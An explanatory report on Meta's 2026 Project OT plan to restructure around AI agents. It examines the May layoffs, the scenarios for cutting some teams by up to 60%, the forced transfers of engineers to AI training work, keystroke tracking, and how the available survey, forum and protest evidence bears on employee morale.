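# Morale, trust and retention at Meta after its plan to shrink some teams by up to 60%

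## The restructuring plan, its partial cancellation and how it became known

Project OT (Organization Transformation) was Meta's 2026 plan to rebuild its work around AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing code, with little human direction. Meta employed nearly 79,000 people at the start of the year. Its executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and scheduled two rounds of restructuring, for May and November. On the night of 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called off planning for the November round. The May round went ahead the next day, and about 8,000 people, a tenth of the staff, lost their jobs.

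The episode's effect on the people who kept their jobs is disputed. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, argued in August and September 2026 that Meta had ended up with low morale and a "mercenary" culture, in which more and more of those who stay do so mostly for the money. To judge the claim, one has to separate what Meta did from what it only planned, and know what employees had heard at each point.

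### From the Hawaii retreat to the layoffs of 20 May

Meta had already laid off 11,000 people in 2022 and another 10,000 in 2023, which Zuckerberg named the "year of efficiency". In early 2025 it cut about 3,600 more, whom he described as low performers, as Fortune (2026) recounted. During the 2022–23 cuts, its share price was falling sharply and it was correcting for growth it had wrongly expected to outlast the pandemic. By 2026 its finances were much stronger. It had made a $60 billion profit on more than $200 billion in revenue the year before, according to Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026). It also planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, with much of it going to AI, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation*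 (2026).

The main account of the plan is *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, an investigation by Katie Paul that Reuters published on 26 August 2026. According to Paul, Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised the plan, called Project OT, in January at their annual leadership retreat at his compound in Hawaii. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would oversee it. The restructuring would come in two "waves", in May and November.

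Meta's leaders kept largely silent about layoffs until late April, so employees learned what they could from the press. On Friday 13 March, Reuters reported that senior executives had told leaders across the company to start planning for cuts of 20% or more. *Meta Doubles Down* (Jordamøn, 2026) puts the figure at roughly 16,000 people. A Meta spokesperson dismissed the Reuters story as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". Executives gave senior managers talking points about preparing staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI, according to *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of Paul's investigation by the Cypriot outlet Politis.

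On 17 April Reuters reported that Meta planned a first wave of layoffs on 20 May, affecting about 10% of staff, or close to 8,000 people. Three sources said that more layoffs would follow in the second half of the year. Executives had not decided when these would happen or how many people they would affect, and might adjust their plans as they watched what AI could do. Meta declined to comment, but six days later it confirmed the 10% cut in a memo to staff and said it would not fill 6,000 open roles, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026).

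On Monday 18 May, two days before the layoffs, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees in another memo that 7,000 of them would move to new AI initiatives and that the company would eliminate managerial roles. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* reported that the layoffs and transfers would affect about 20% of the workforce. Some of the transfers had already happened. One destination was the Applied AI unit, which produces training material for Meta's AI models. Many people were moved there without being asked.

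Layoff notices went out by email at 4 a.m. on Wednesday 20 May in Singapore and were to follow in the early morning, local time, in Britain, the United States and other countries. The offices were mostly empty because Gale had told people to work from home. Zuckerberg had met his senior executives only hours before and stopped the planning for November. If he held that meeting at night in California, the first people had already lost their jobs, since the Singapore notices went out at 1 p.m. on Tuesday, California time. On Wednesday morning he wrote to employees that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs that year, according to The New York Times' *Meta Lays Off 8,000 Employees, as A.I. Casualties Mount*.

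Meta's filing for the second quarter listed 75,472 employees at the end of June. *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, from the technology site The Next Web, points out that this number still included roughly 8,000 people who were leaving. Without them, the company had about 67,500 employees.

### What the 60% figure was

Two people familiar with Project OT told Paul that executives had used scenario-planning exercises to explore cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Sixty percent was therefore the top of a range that leaders looked at for particular teams. Such a scenario describes how a team would run with far fewer people, and a company can draw up several without adopting any.

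Nor does a team that shrinks by 60% have to lay off 60% of its members. Meta's planners had four ways of making a team smaller:

- laying people off
- transferring them to new units
- closing vacant positions
- pushing out people whom Meta rated as poor performers

The first wave gives a rough sense of how these combine. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, moved another 7,000 and closed 6,000 vacancies, so a little over half of the 15,000 people who left their teams lost their jobs. If the same split held in a team that shrank by 60%, about 32% of its members would lose their jobs and 28% would move to other work at Meta. This is only an illustration, because the scenarios may have assumed a quite different split, and vacancies and performance exits would also change the figures.

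The cuts that took place were smaller but still substantial. By the end of May, some engineering units had lost as much as 30% of their people through layoffs and transfers combined, according to TechSpot, a technology news site that summarised the investigation. Orosz heard of teams that lost 30% to 40%. On these figures, the first wave alone took the worst-hit teams between half and two-thirds of the way to the 60% reduction in the most drastic scenario.

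In another internal document, a human-resources executive projected that company-wide layoffs would match or exceed the cuts of around 25% in 2022–23. A quarter of 79,000 people is close to 20,000. If the executive meant a share of the workforce, and meant both waves together, the May layoffs came to well under half of the total, and most of the rest would have had to come in November. The projection fits reasonably well with the "20% or more" that Reuters had reported in March, but it was one executive's forecast, not an approved target.

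### Pods, "builders" and fewer managers

The structure Meta was aiming for was older than Project OT. In 2025 Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, travelled to Asia, where they admired how start-ups had organised themselves around AI. Gleit later told Reuters, according to The Next Web, that practices in Meta's Singapore office had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York" and that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up.

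Also in 2025, Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot with five small "tech pods". Each had two or three engineers and a designer, all working with AI tools. The pods had to produce prototypes in four-week sprints, while Meta's product teams normally planned in six-month cycles. By October, about three months before the retreat in Hawaii, an internal document titled "AI-Native Playbook" was encouraging other teams to copy the model, according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, another summary of the Reuters findings.

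Under the playbook, a pod of three to five people would replace a product team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all be called "builders", on the theory that with AI tools a designer can write some of the code and an engineer can do some of the design. "Agent-assisted analysis" would set each day's priorities. The playbook would also remove layers of middle management, leaving a single unit head to oversee 30 to 50 people, or roughly ten pods.

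Pod leads, who had no formal authority as managers, would direct day-to-day work under what Meta called a "village approach". The approach confused some of the people who had to carry it out. TechSpot reported that one employee with a pod to run had complained in an internal post of getting neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff. Unit heads would have help from human-resources staff and from "AI systems", which Meta declined to describe. Meta insisted that people, not AI, made decisions on ratings and promotions.

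To help decide whom to keep, Meta built a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical "10X Performer" employees. People familiar with the planning said the company meant to spend part of the savings from job cuts on very large pay packages for top AI engineers.

Much of the design was public well before August. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* drew on a March report by Business Insider to describe a pilot among about 1,000 people in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. They received titles such as "AI Builder" and "AI Pod Lead". The public did not know how many jobs the executives thought the design might eliminate.

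Zuckerberg's decision on 19 May stopped the planning for November but did not affect the pods. Gale had told staff in her memo of 18 May that many parts of the company could now run with a flatter structure, and by June at least 11 units had adopted some version of it. Meta may have reduced its number of managers too far for its own purposes. Hale (2026) reported in *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* that by 11 September the company wanted more managers for its AI work.

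### Meta's reply, and the unexplained reversal

Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign team structures and shift people into priority areas, such as producing training data for AI models. It also confirmed that it had planned two waves and that the most drastic scenarios would have shrunk some teams by up to 60%, but it declined to name the units and said the exercise had left out several major ones. Meta said that the scenarios had always allowed for moving people instead of laying them off, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. It added that its leaders dropped the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs.

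In a statement that Arise News printed, Meta said it had "asked some teams to conduct a scenario planning exercise" on the possible effects of transfers, closed vacancies and cuts. It said that, as a result, thousands of employees moved to priority work on new teams. Meta added that it had not gone ahead with every scenario, "and it was never assumed we would".

Most of this is compatible with what Paul reported. Her sources said "many" teams and Meta said "some", and outsiders can't tell which is fairer because the units weren't named. The larger difference is over how serious the plan was, since Meta's wording makes it sound like routine contingency planning. But the plan had a code name, Project OT, and a timetable with two dates, a human-resources executive had forecast the scale of the layoffs, and Meta carried out the first half on schedule. It seems likely that executives intended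 a large second round in November but had not yet fixed its size. The 60% scenarios are weaker evidence of intent, because planners who draw up a range usually expect the result to fall somewhere within it.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course, and Meta did not make him available for comment. Paul reported that by then employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for, and some investors were asking what the spending on AI had produced. Several retellings presented these circumstances as causes. Politis wrote that the backlash and the disappointing results "led" Zuckerberg to abandon the second wave, and The Next Web wrote that Meta gave up the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver.

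Some evidence supports the technological explanation. Reuters' sources had said in April that executives might adjust the later cuts according to the progress of AI. At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that the development of agents over at least the previous four months, a period that includes the decision in mid-May, "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". But he said this two months after the decision, and a chief executive facing a staff revolt would have had a motive to stop the cuts however capable the agents were. The difference matters to anyone still working there, because employees had some power over the plan if the protests moved him, but if he was waiting for better agents, he had only postponed it. At the July meeting he predicted that the benefits would arrive within three to six months.

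### Who reported what

Paul worked from scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and from interviews with more than 20 people, but the individual claims rest on fewer sources. She based her account of Project OT's overall vision on a planning document and three people familiar with the project, and her account of the two waves on several planning documents. The 60% figure came from two of those three people, and Meta has since confirmed it in the qualified form described above. The projection of a cut of 25% or more came from one executive in one document. She also cited one document for the cancellation, though Meta's own account of the second wave supports it.

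Other outlets were less careful when they repeated the story. Politis attributed the 60% scenarios to planning documents, where Paul had attributed them to people. TechSpot wrote that internal planning "called for" the cuts, a stronger claim than that executives explored them.

Orosz talks to engineers at Meta, so his articles report first-hand on what they have seen and felt and on the job offers they have received. But he relied on Reuters for Project OT, and he had already formed his view of Meta before he knew about the project. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026), published on 16 June, accused the company's leaders of wrecking a proven engineering culture, based only on the layoffs and forced transfers.

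In mid-August, before the Reuters investigation, Orosz reported in his regular news column, *The Pulse*, that engineers were resigning and that Meta was offering them shares to stay. He wondered whether Meta had made a massive mistake by treating engineers as commodities and turning its culture into a "mercenary" one. None of the engineers he quoted there used that word. It was his own judgement of what they told him, and he did not base it on the 60% figure.

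Orosz returned to the subject in *The Pulse* after the investigation came out and wrote with more confidence, stating that Meta "creates an internal 'mercenary' culture", knowingly or not. Paying subscribers received the article a week before the free version. In it he also guessed at what Meta had been preparing: "I suspect a 30-40% company-wide layoff was planned." That range is consistent with a projection of 25% or more, but Reuters reported no company-wide figure of that size. If Meta is right that its leaders had not yet set the numbers for November, there was no planned total to estimate.

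Orosz also went further than his source in other places without saying so. He wrote in his headline that Meta "wanted" to reduce teams by 60%, and he treated a presentation obtained by Reuters, which compared traditional teams with AI-native ones, as proof that leaders intended cuts of that size. The pod sizes do not prove this. Replacing ten people with a pod of five would be a 50% cut, and replacing twenty with a pod of three would be an 85% cut, so 60% is within the range but does not follow from it. One old team could also become two pods. Orosz wrote that human resources had projected a bigger layoff than that of 2022–23, but the projection in the document was for one as big or bigger. He also took the investigation to show that Meta's AI initiatives were aimed at laying off as many people as possible, whereas Paul had reported only that employees were convinced the initiatives were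 partly aimed at replacing them.

### What employees knew, and when

Put side by side, the dates show a long gap between what executives were planning and what their staff could have known.

| What | When it happened | When employees could know |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for large layoffs | From January | 13 March, from the press |
| Layoff of 10% | 20 May | 17 April, from the press; 23 April, from Meta |
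| Transfer of 7,000 people | Partly before 20 May | Some on being moved; the total on 18 May, from Meta |
| A second round of layoffs | Planned for November | 17 April, from the press, without a month or a size |
| End of planning for that round | 19 May | 20 May, indirectly, from Zuckerberg's note; 26 August in full |
| Scenarios of up to 60%, and the projection of 25% or more | Before 19 May | 26 August, from the press |

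Employees lived through the first wave of layoffs, the transfers and a programme that tracked their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. They learned the full scale of the plan only three months after Zuckerberg had dropped its second half. By then, the share of favourable answers in Meta's internal staff survey had fallen from 74% to 55%, and Orosz had described staff engineers leaving for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the 60% figure cannot have caused either. Fear of a second round could have, because Reuters had reported in April that one was coming and Zuckerberg had ruled out company-wide layoffs in his note only until the end of the year. The effect of that fear is hard to separate from the effect of seeing 8,000 colleagues laid off, since the same people experienced both in the same weeks.

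## What the measures of morale show

Meta's twice-yearly Pulse survey is the only measure of morale that covers most of its staff. The survey's favourable score fell from 74% to 55%, according to Politis and other outlets that summarised the Reuters investigation. The other evidence comes from one executive, people who chose to post anonymously or talk to journalists, and people angry enough to protest.

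### The fall from 74% to 55%

Meta has not published the survey, and the press accounts leave out which questions the score is based on, when the survey ran and what share of staff answered. Each omission makes the 19-point fall harder to interpret.

The Next Web describes the figure as a sentiment score, which suggests that it pools the answers to many questions, as staff surveys commonly do. Pooled scores tend to move slowly. AlphaStreet's *Survey reveals low employee morale at Facebook* reports that in a 2018 survey at the company, as Meta was then called, the share of employees who were optimistic about its future fell from 84% to 52%, but overall favourability fell only from 73% to 70%. A 19-point fall in a pooled score would therefore be highly unusual. If the 2026 figure came from a single question, such as one about the company's future, the fall would be smaller than the 32-point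 drop in optimism in 2018.

The missing response rate is probably less of a problem. The Information reported that more than 57,000 of some 63,000 employees, or about 90%, answered the Pulse survey in late 2021. If the same share answered in 2026, counting every nonrespondent as content would raise the score to only about 60%. The score could also overstate morale. Some employees may not have trusted Meta to keep their answers confidential, especially that spring, when it had begun recording their keystrokes, and they would have had reason to answer more favorably than they felt.

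The people Meta transferred to AI work also cannot account for most of the fall. About 7,000 people moved, a little over 9% of a workforce of roughly 75,000. If they had been as content as everyone else beforehand and had given no favourable answers afterwards, the company's score would have dropped by only about seven points. The other 12 points had to come from people Meta had not moved.

The most important gap is the survey's dates. Without them, it is unclear whether the survey measured the effect of the layoffs or the effect of waiting for them. Meta's earlier surveys suggest that it runs them at regular times of year. One took place in October 2018, according to Fortune (2018), and another in October 2022. The spring 2023 survey ran from 26 April to 10 May, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's site, which is not a strong source.

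If Meta ran the survey in the same weeks in 2026, employees knew about the 10% cut and had read about a second round when they answered, but most did not yet know whether they would lose their jobs. The 55% would then reflect job insecurity and anger about computer tracking, but not the loss of 8,000 colleagues. If Meta ran the survey in June, the figure would also reflect the layoffs and transfers, and perhaps some relief at Zuckerberg's note of 20 May. The spring dates seem somewhat more likely, but only because Meta has used them before.

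### Bosworth's remark

On 2 June, two weeks after the layoffs, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees at an internal session called "Tuesdays with Boz" that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". He then said it was maybe not the worst in his 20 years there, but "definitely up there". Business Insider obtained the remarks, and PetaPixel's *Meta is Increasing the Snack Budget After Staff Morale Plummets* (2026) repeats them. Bosworth said the low point was "probably" Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over a British consulting firm that had taken the personal data of millions of users for political advertising.

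Bosworth's remark is one man's impression. He was in charge of the AI transformation, and angry employees had confronted him directly, so he may have seen more of the worst feeling than most people at Meta. But an executive has little to gain by telling staff that morale is terrible on his watch, and he had two decades of the company's history to compare it with. He may also have seen the Pulse results, in which case his remark is not independent of them.

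In a memo the same month, Bosworth admitted that leaders had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" and had undermined employees' trust in their own prospects, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*. The first admission is convenient for management because it blames the explanation rather than the cuts. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* notes that the company largely stood by the reorganisation.

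### Earlier low points

Survey results from Meta's earlier bad years have also leaked. The 2018 and 2021 figures below come from AlphaStreet and The Information, and the 2022–23 figures come from Digital Planet, a site at Tufts University.

| Survey | Measure | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Overall favourability | 73% (2017) | 70% |
| October 2018 | Optimistic about the company's future | 84% (2017) | 52% |
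| October 2018 | Proud to work there | 87% (2017) | 70% |
| Late 2021 | Company makes the world better | 51% (2020) | 50% |
| Spring 2023 | Confident in leadership | 31% (October 2022) | 26% |
| Spring 2023 | Feel valued | 58% (October 2022) | 43% |
| 2026 | Favourable score | 74% | 55% |

If the favourable score of 2026 and the overall favourability of 2018 are the same index, morale was much lower in 2026 than in 2018, the year of Cambridge Analytica, and Bosworth had the order wrong. There is some evidence that Meta keeps its survey questions the same over time. In 2018, 53% of employees said that the company made the world better, and The Information reported in 2021 that the result for that question was three points lower than three years earlier, which matches the 2018 figure. But that question is separate from the favourability index, and the match covers only three years.

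Bosworth's memory and the numbers may both be right. In 2018 employees lost pride in Facebook and faith in its future while the overall score barely moved, so they were probably still fairly happy with their own work and managers. Fortune reported that stock vesting that November was also worth 34% less than at its July peak. In 2026 the company was making record profits, but employees feared for their own jobs. A longtime employee could well remember the public disgrace as worse. The October 2018 survey also came seven months after the scandal broke, when the worst may have passed.

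The layoffs of 2022–23 are a closer comparison. Between October 2022, just before the first of them, and the following spring, the share of employees who felt valued fell by 15 points. Confidence in leadership fell by only five points, but it started at 31%, so most employees already lacked it before the layoffs. The spring survey came before the last round of cuts, at the end of May 2023. Results for a single question usually move more than a score pooled from several, so a 19-point drop in a pooled score would mean that morale fell further in 2026 than in 2022–23. But nobody outside Meta can be sure without results for the same question from both periods.

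People said much the same in 2023 as in 2026. *Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of shattering the ‘morale and confidence’* (Prakash, 2023) quotes an employee who told Zuckerberg in an internal chat that he had shattered the morale of "many high performers" and asked why they should stay. Fortune (2023) reported that work slowed because employees did not know what to work on, or whether to work at all.

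By September 2023, though, morale was improving. Fortune reported that some perks had returned and that whole divisions were ordering branded T-shirts again, an expense nobody would have thought worthwhile a few months earlier. The T-shirts are weak evidence, but the morale score is better evidence. Before it fell in 2026, it was 74%, one point above the 2017 figure. If both figures come from the same index, morale at Meta had recovered completely from the 2022–23 layoffs and the smaller cut of early 2025.

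Morale recovered only after the cuts had ended. Meta's share price had already risen by more than 70% between January and April 2023, as Prakash notes, yet in the survey that began the following week fewer than half of employees felt valued. This fits the idea that morale recovers once employees believe the layoffs are over, and that a rising share price is not enough by itself, though one episode is too little evidence to establish it.

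A company's score can also recover because its workforce has changed, even if the employees who stayed are no happier. Orosz points out that Meta hired enough people in 2024 and 2025 to return to its 2022 headcount. Many of the employees counted in the 74% had therefore never been through a layoff at Meta, and some of the unhappiest employees of 2023 had presumably left.

### Ratings sites and anonymous forums

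Current and former employees review their employers on Glassdoor. When Glassdoor's *Meta reviews* page had 18,102 reviews, 53% of reviewers would recommend the company to a friend and 43% approved of Zuckerberg. At 18,279 reviews, these figures were 49% and 37%, while the average rating stayed at 3.5 stars out of 5. This decline presumably came after the layoffs, because the page already included a review from 13 June at the lower count.

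The change is easy to overstate because only 177 reviews, about 1% of the total, separate the two counts. Even if all 177 reviewers had disapproved of Zuckerberg, they would have moved a simple average by less than half a point. Glassdoor must therefore give recent reviews far more weight than old ones, so its percentages respond quickly but a small number of new reviewers can move them a long way.

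Zuckerberg's approval rating had been 99% in 2013 and 88% in 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Meta also laid off staff in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so we can't tell how much of the fall since 2021 is due to events in 2026.

The anonymous app Blind has the advantage of verifying where its users work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that users can post in private channels open only to employees of one company. Tech Brew reported that by June, negative posts about Meta's turn to AI had flooded Blind.

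People decide for themselves whether to post on a forum, and those with a grievance have more reason to post than those who are content. Suppose that one in ten unhappy employees posts, but only one in a hundred of the others. If 26% of the staff are unhappy, they will make up 78% of the people posting, and if 45% are unhappy, they will make up 89%. (The posting rates are invented. The 26% and 45% are the Pulse scores subtracted from 100%, so they include neutral answers.) A reader of this forum would think the company miserable in both cases and would hardly notice that the number of unhappy people had grown by almost three quarters.

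Something like this may have happened after the "low performer" cuts of February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported posts on Blind in which former employees said the company had laid them off during parental or medical leave despite good ratings. Those posts would have suggested a very low Pulse score, but the 74% score almost certainly dates from later that year, since the survey is half-yearly.

Interviews have a similar bias, because journalists talk to the people who are willing to talk to them. Myle's *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg’s Leadership* repeats an Instagram employee's claim to Wired that everyone except the executives was unhappy. This cannot be literally true if 55% of answers in the Pulse survey were favourable. Orosz's conclusion that the layoffs and transfers led to low morale rests partly on talks with some of the hardest-hit teams, whose key engineers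 Meta had reassigned. Still, interviews and forums can show why people are unhappy, which a score cannot, and employees may say things there that they would not tell their employer.

Some of the unhappiness extended beyond Meta. More than a dozen workers at several large technology companies told The Philadelphia Inquirer in May that people cooperated less, employees and managers were more suspicious of each other, and workers worried constantly about money. Myle calls Meta an outlier because job satisfaction in the United States reached a record 68.9% in 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of workers. A fair comparison would be with other technology companies that had announced layoffs.

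### Protest

Protests show how strongly people feel more reliably than how many people feel that way. The Next Web reported that staff began replying directly to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, a mild joke that presumably referred to the layoffs as the elephant in the room.

In June, an employee interrupted a livestreamed internal presentation, complained in crude terms about being at the company's beck and call, and told the presenters to pass on an insult to a senior AI executive. Mediaite's *Meta Employee Hijacks Livestreamed Meeting and Rants About Top Exec* reports that thousands of workers attended, while The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* describes the call as open to thousands, so the real audience may have been smaller. Wired, which broke the story, connected the incident with wider frustration in the Applied AI unit, but the outburst alone is evidence of only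 one employee's anger.

Labour organising would be stronger evidence, because it takes sustained effort from many people. TechSpot and The Next Web report that it gained ground at Meta, but neither gives a number of members or meetings. CXM's *Meta’s Employee Morale Crisis* mentions petitions, flyers in toilet cubicles and union votes at Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon as a group, so it does not establish that anyone at Meta voted on a union. The only protest with a head count is a petition against computer tracking, which more than 1,600 employees signed, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). That is about 2% of the staff, though many people who agree with a petition will not sign it in a year of layoffs.

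### Before 19 May, and after the August revelations

Morale was falling before the first round of layoffs on 20 May, and so before Zuckerberg called off the second. Politis describes alarm spreading after the press reports of March and anger deepening in April, when employees learned of the tracking and flooded the internal network with complaints. Employees were reacting partly to plans they had only read about and partly to the tracking, which Meta was already carrying out.

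Bosworth's remark, the outburst and the decline on Glassdoor all came later, after the layoffs and transfers had added to employees' grievances. One employee posted a meme on an internal forum that read "0 days since our last nonsense", The Straits Times reported on 1 July.

Hardly any of the evidence could reflect the news of the 60% scenarios on 26 August. The higher of the two Glassdoor counts might, because the site does not date its totals. Orosz wrote of low morale just after the Reuters story, but he was describing the months before it. If Meta held a Pulse survey in October, as it did in 2018 and 2022, it would be the first to measure how employees reacted to the news. No results appear to have become public by early December 2026.

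## Forced transfers and the tracking of employees' computers

The people Meta transferred to AI work can account for less than half of the fall in its favourable score, but they gave some of the bitterest descriptions of that spring. Thousands of engineers, many of whom had chosen their own teams, ended up writing exercises for AI models. In the same weeks, Meta began recording keystrokes and mouse movements on the computers of its American staff. Both measures went ahead, unlike the second wave of layoffs, and both convinced employees that they were training AI to replace them.

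### From bootcamp to "the draft"

For most of its history, Meta hired engineers for the company as a whole rather than for particular teams, according to Orosz, with occasional exceptions for staff engineers and above. Newcomers spent six weeks in a "bootcamp", where they learned how Meta built software, talked to several teams with vacancies and did small tasks for them before settling on one. Changing teams later was also easy, and engineers often initiated the move.

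This freedom affected engineers' careers as well as their comfort. Meta judged them heavily on their individual impact, so those who could choose a team could also choose work that was likely to earn a good rating. Orosz dates the decline of team selection through the bootcamp to about 2024, so longer-serving engineers had more to lose than people hired after that, some of whom may never have had much choice.

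Maher Saba, a vice president of engineering, announced the Applied AI unit in March and invited volunteers. By 9 April he was no longer asking for volunteers. Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) quotes a memo in which he told an employee that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" and that "the transfers aren't optional". According to Orosz, product teams were ordered in late April to give up 30% to 50% of their engineers.

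Another round of transfers, which staff called "the draft", followed in May. Meta told managers to present the unit as a priority that came "directly from Mark" and promised that those who joined would be safe from the layoffs, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Most of the affected employees found out from an unexpected email, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Employees told Wired that they could either join or quit, according to a summary in The Free Press Journal.

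If Saba's description of the selection was accurate, a good record made an engineer more likely to lose a job they liked, whereas in an ordinary layoff it might have protected them. Infrastructure teams told Orosz that in some cases they had lost their best people. One engineer compared the process to *The Hunger Games*, in which a lottery picks the victims, so the selection seems to have looked random to at least some who watched it.

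### How many people moved

The published figures seem to conflict, mainly because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | People moved to AI work of all kinds | Janelle Gale's memo, 18 May |
| About 2,000 | People in the Applied AI unit on 20 May | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| About 6,500 | People in the Applied AI unit in June | WIRED |
| 4,000–5,000 | Engineers in the unit, out of about 25,000 at Meta | Orosz, June |
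| 30–50% | Share of engineers that core teams had to give up | Orosz, June |
| 20–30% | Share of engineers that infrastructure and product teams lost to AI training | Orosz, August |

The 7,000 transferred employees were split between Applied AI and other groups. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) names three other destinations: the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which also develops agents; Central Analytics, which was to measure productivity; and Enterprise Solutions, which Gale had yet to explain. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) also describes several new groups.

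The figure of 6,500 people in Applied AI comes from WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026). If all of them were among Gale's 7,000, only 500 people would have been left for the other three groups. More likely, the 6,500 included some people outside her count, such as the volunteers from March. The unit's growth from 2,000 people in May is easier to explain, since Gale had said some employees would learn of their transfers on the day of the layoffs.

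Orosz estimates that the unit has 4,000 to 5,000 engineers, or 16% to 20% of Meta's engineers. Meta has not confirmed this estimate, but it is the best available for the whole company. In August he also wrote that Meta had reassigned 20% to 30% of its software engineers. The upper end is too high for the whole company, because 30% of Meta's 25,000 engineers is 7,500, more than everyone in Applied AI, including the product managers. It is plausible for the infrastructure and product teams alone, which is how he used it elsewhere in the article.

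The range of 30% to 50% may also be right, but only for some teams. If 4,000 to 5,000 engineers came from teams that each gave up that share, those teams had 8,000 to 17,000 engineers in total before the draft. That is between a third and two-thirds of Meta's engineers, so the other teams must have lost hardly anyone. Some core teams may also have given up fewer people than they were ordered to, which would explain why Orosz's figure was lower in August. Infrastructure and security teams were hit especially hard, according to Orosz, who had talked to several of their engineers.

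### Writing problems for a machine

Applied AI mainly produces training material for models that write code. An engineer thinks of a task that a model should be able to do, writes automatic tests to check the result, and packages the task and tests in a container, a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The engineer then reads the code that one or more models write in response and gives feedback on it. Engineers also do simpler labelling, such as creating a website and judging whether it looks good, but Orosz reports that this is less common.

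The tests are valuable because they let a computer mark a model's work without human help. A model can then attempt the same problem thousands of times during training and learn from the attempts that pass. The problems also have to be hard. The State of AI describes them as ones Meta's models could not yet solve, so an engineer has to find the limits of what a model can do and write tests that bad code will not pass by accident.

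That is skilled work. In a leaked recording of an internal meeting in April, Zuckerberg said Meta was using employees because its engineers had "significantly higher" intelligence than outside contractors, according to The Free Press Journal. Contractors who can do the work are also expensive. Orosz reports that suppliers offer developers more than $100 an hour, and he passes on an industry rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on such material than on training runs.

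Meta also had an executive, Alexandr Wang, who had long believed in this approach. In 2024 he called a lack of data "the biggest blocker" for many of the abilities he wanted to give models, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta put him in charge of its new superintelligence team in 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the training-data company he co-founded. Orosz thinks both the forced transfers and the tracking "surely" came from Wang, although the unit reports to Bosworth. He cites their resemblance to Scale's methods and engineers who blamed Wang and Zuckerberg.

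Most of the engineers Orosz talked to found the work repetitive and struggled to stay motivated. One employee told WIRED, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden", and added that people in the unit barely interacted with anyone. Around 50 people reported to each manager, which probably made morale worse. Another employee said that almost everyone there seemed unhappy.

One engineer in the unit disagreed. This person found the work motivating and interesting by varying the technologies in their tasks and setting themselves challenges, and expected more ordinary software engineering after the training phase. Orosz holds the engineer up as an example to the others, but WIRED talked to only three current employees in a unit of 6,500, so it is hard to know how typical either view is.

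### Would loss of purpose be enough?

Drafted engineers kept their salaries but lost, all at once, their choice of work, their colleagues, some of their career prospects and their sense of purpose. Experiments can isolate the loss of purpose and test whether it reduces effort when pay stays the same.

The best-known experiments are in *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), by the behavioural economists Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec. They paid students to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters. The first sheet earned 55 cents, each further sheet earned five cents less than the one before, and students could stop at any time.

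All the students were offered the same pay, but the experimenters treated their finished sheets differently. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. They completed 9.0 sheets on average. Another group completed 6.8 when the experimenter put each sheet on a pile without looking at it, and a third completed 6.3 when the experimenter shredded each sheet immediately. At these average stopping points, the pay for a sheet was about 15 cents for students whose work the experimenter acknowledged and 28 cents for those who saw it shredded. Nobody checked the shredded sheets, so those students could have cheated and earned more for less work, yet they stopped sooner.

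When the experimenter didn't look at the sheets, the loss of output was 84% as large as when the experimenter shredded them.

In a second experiment, students earned $2 for the first Lego figure they built and 11 cents less for each one after that. Those who could see their finished figures lined up built 10.6 on average. Others, who watched the experimenter take each figure apart while they worked on the next, built an average of 7.2, about a third fewer.

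Loss of purpose can therefore reduce effort by itself. The size of the effect at Meta is uncertain, because the students did trivial tasks for small sums, worked for about an hour at most, and could leave when they liked. An engineer who stops writing training tasks risks a poor rating or has to resign, so the number of tasks might not fall even if motivation collapses.

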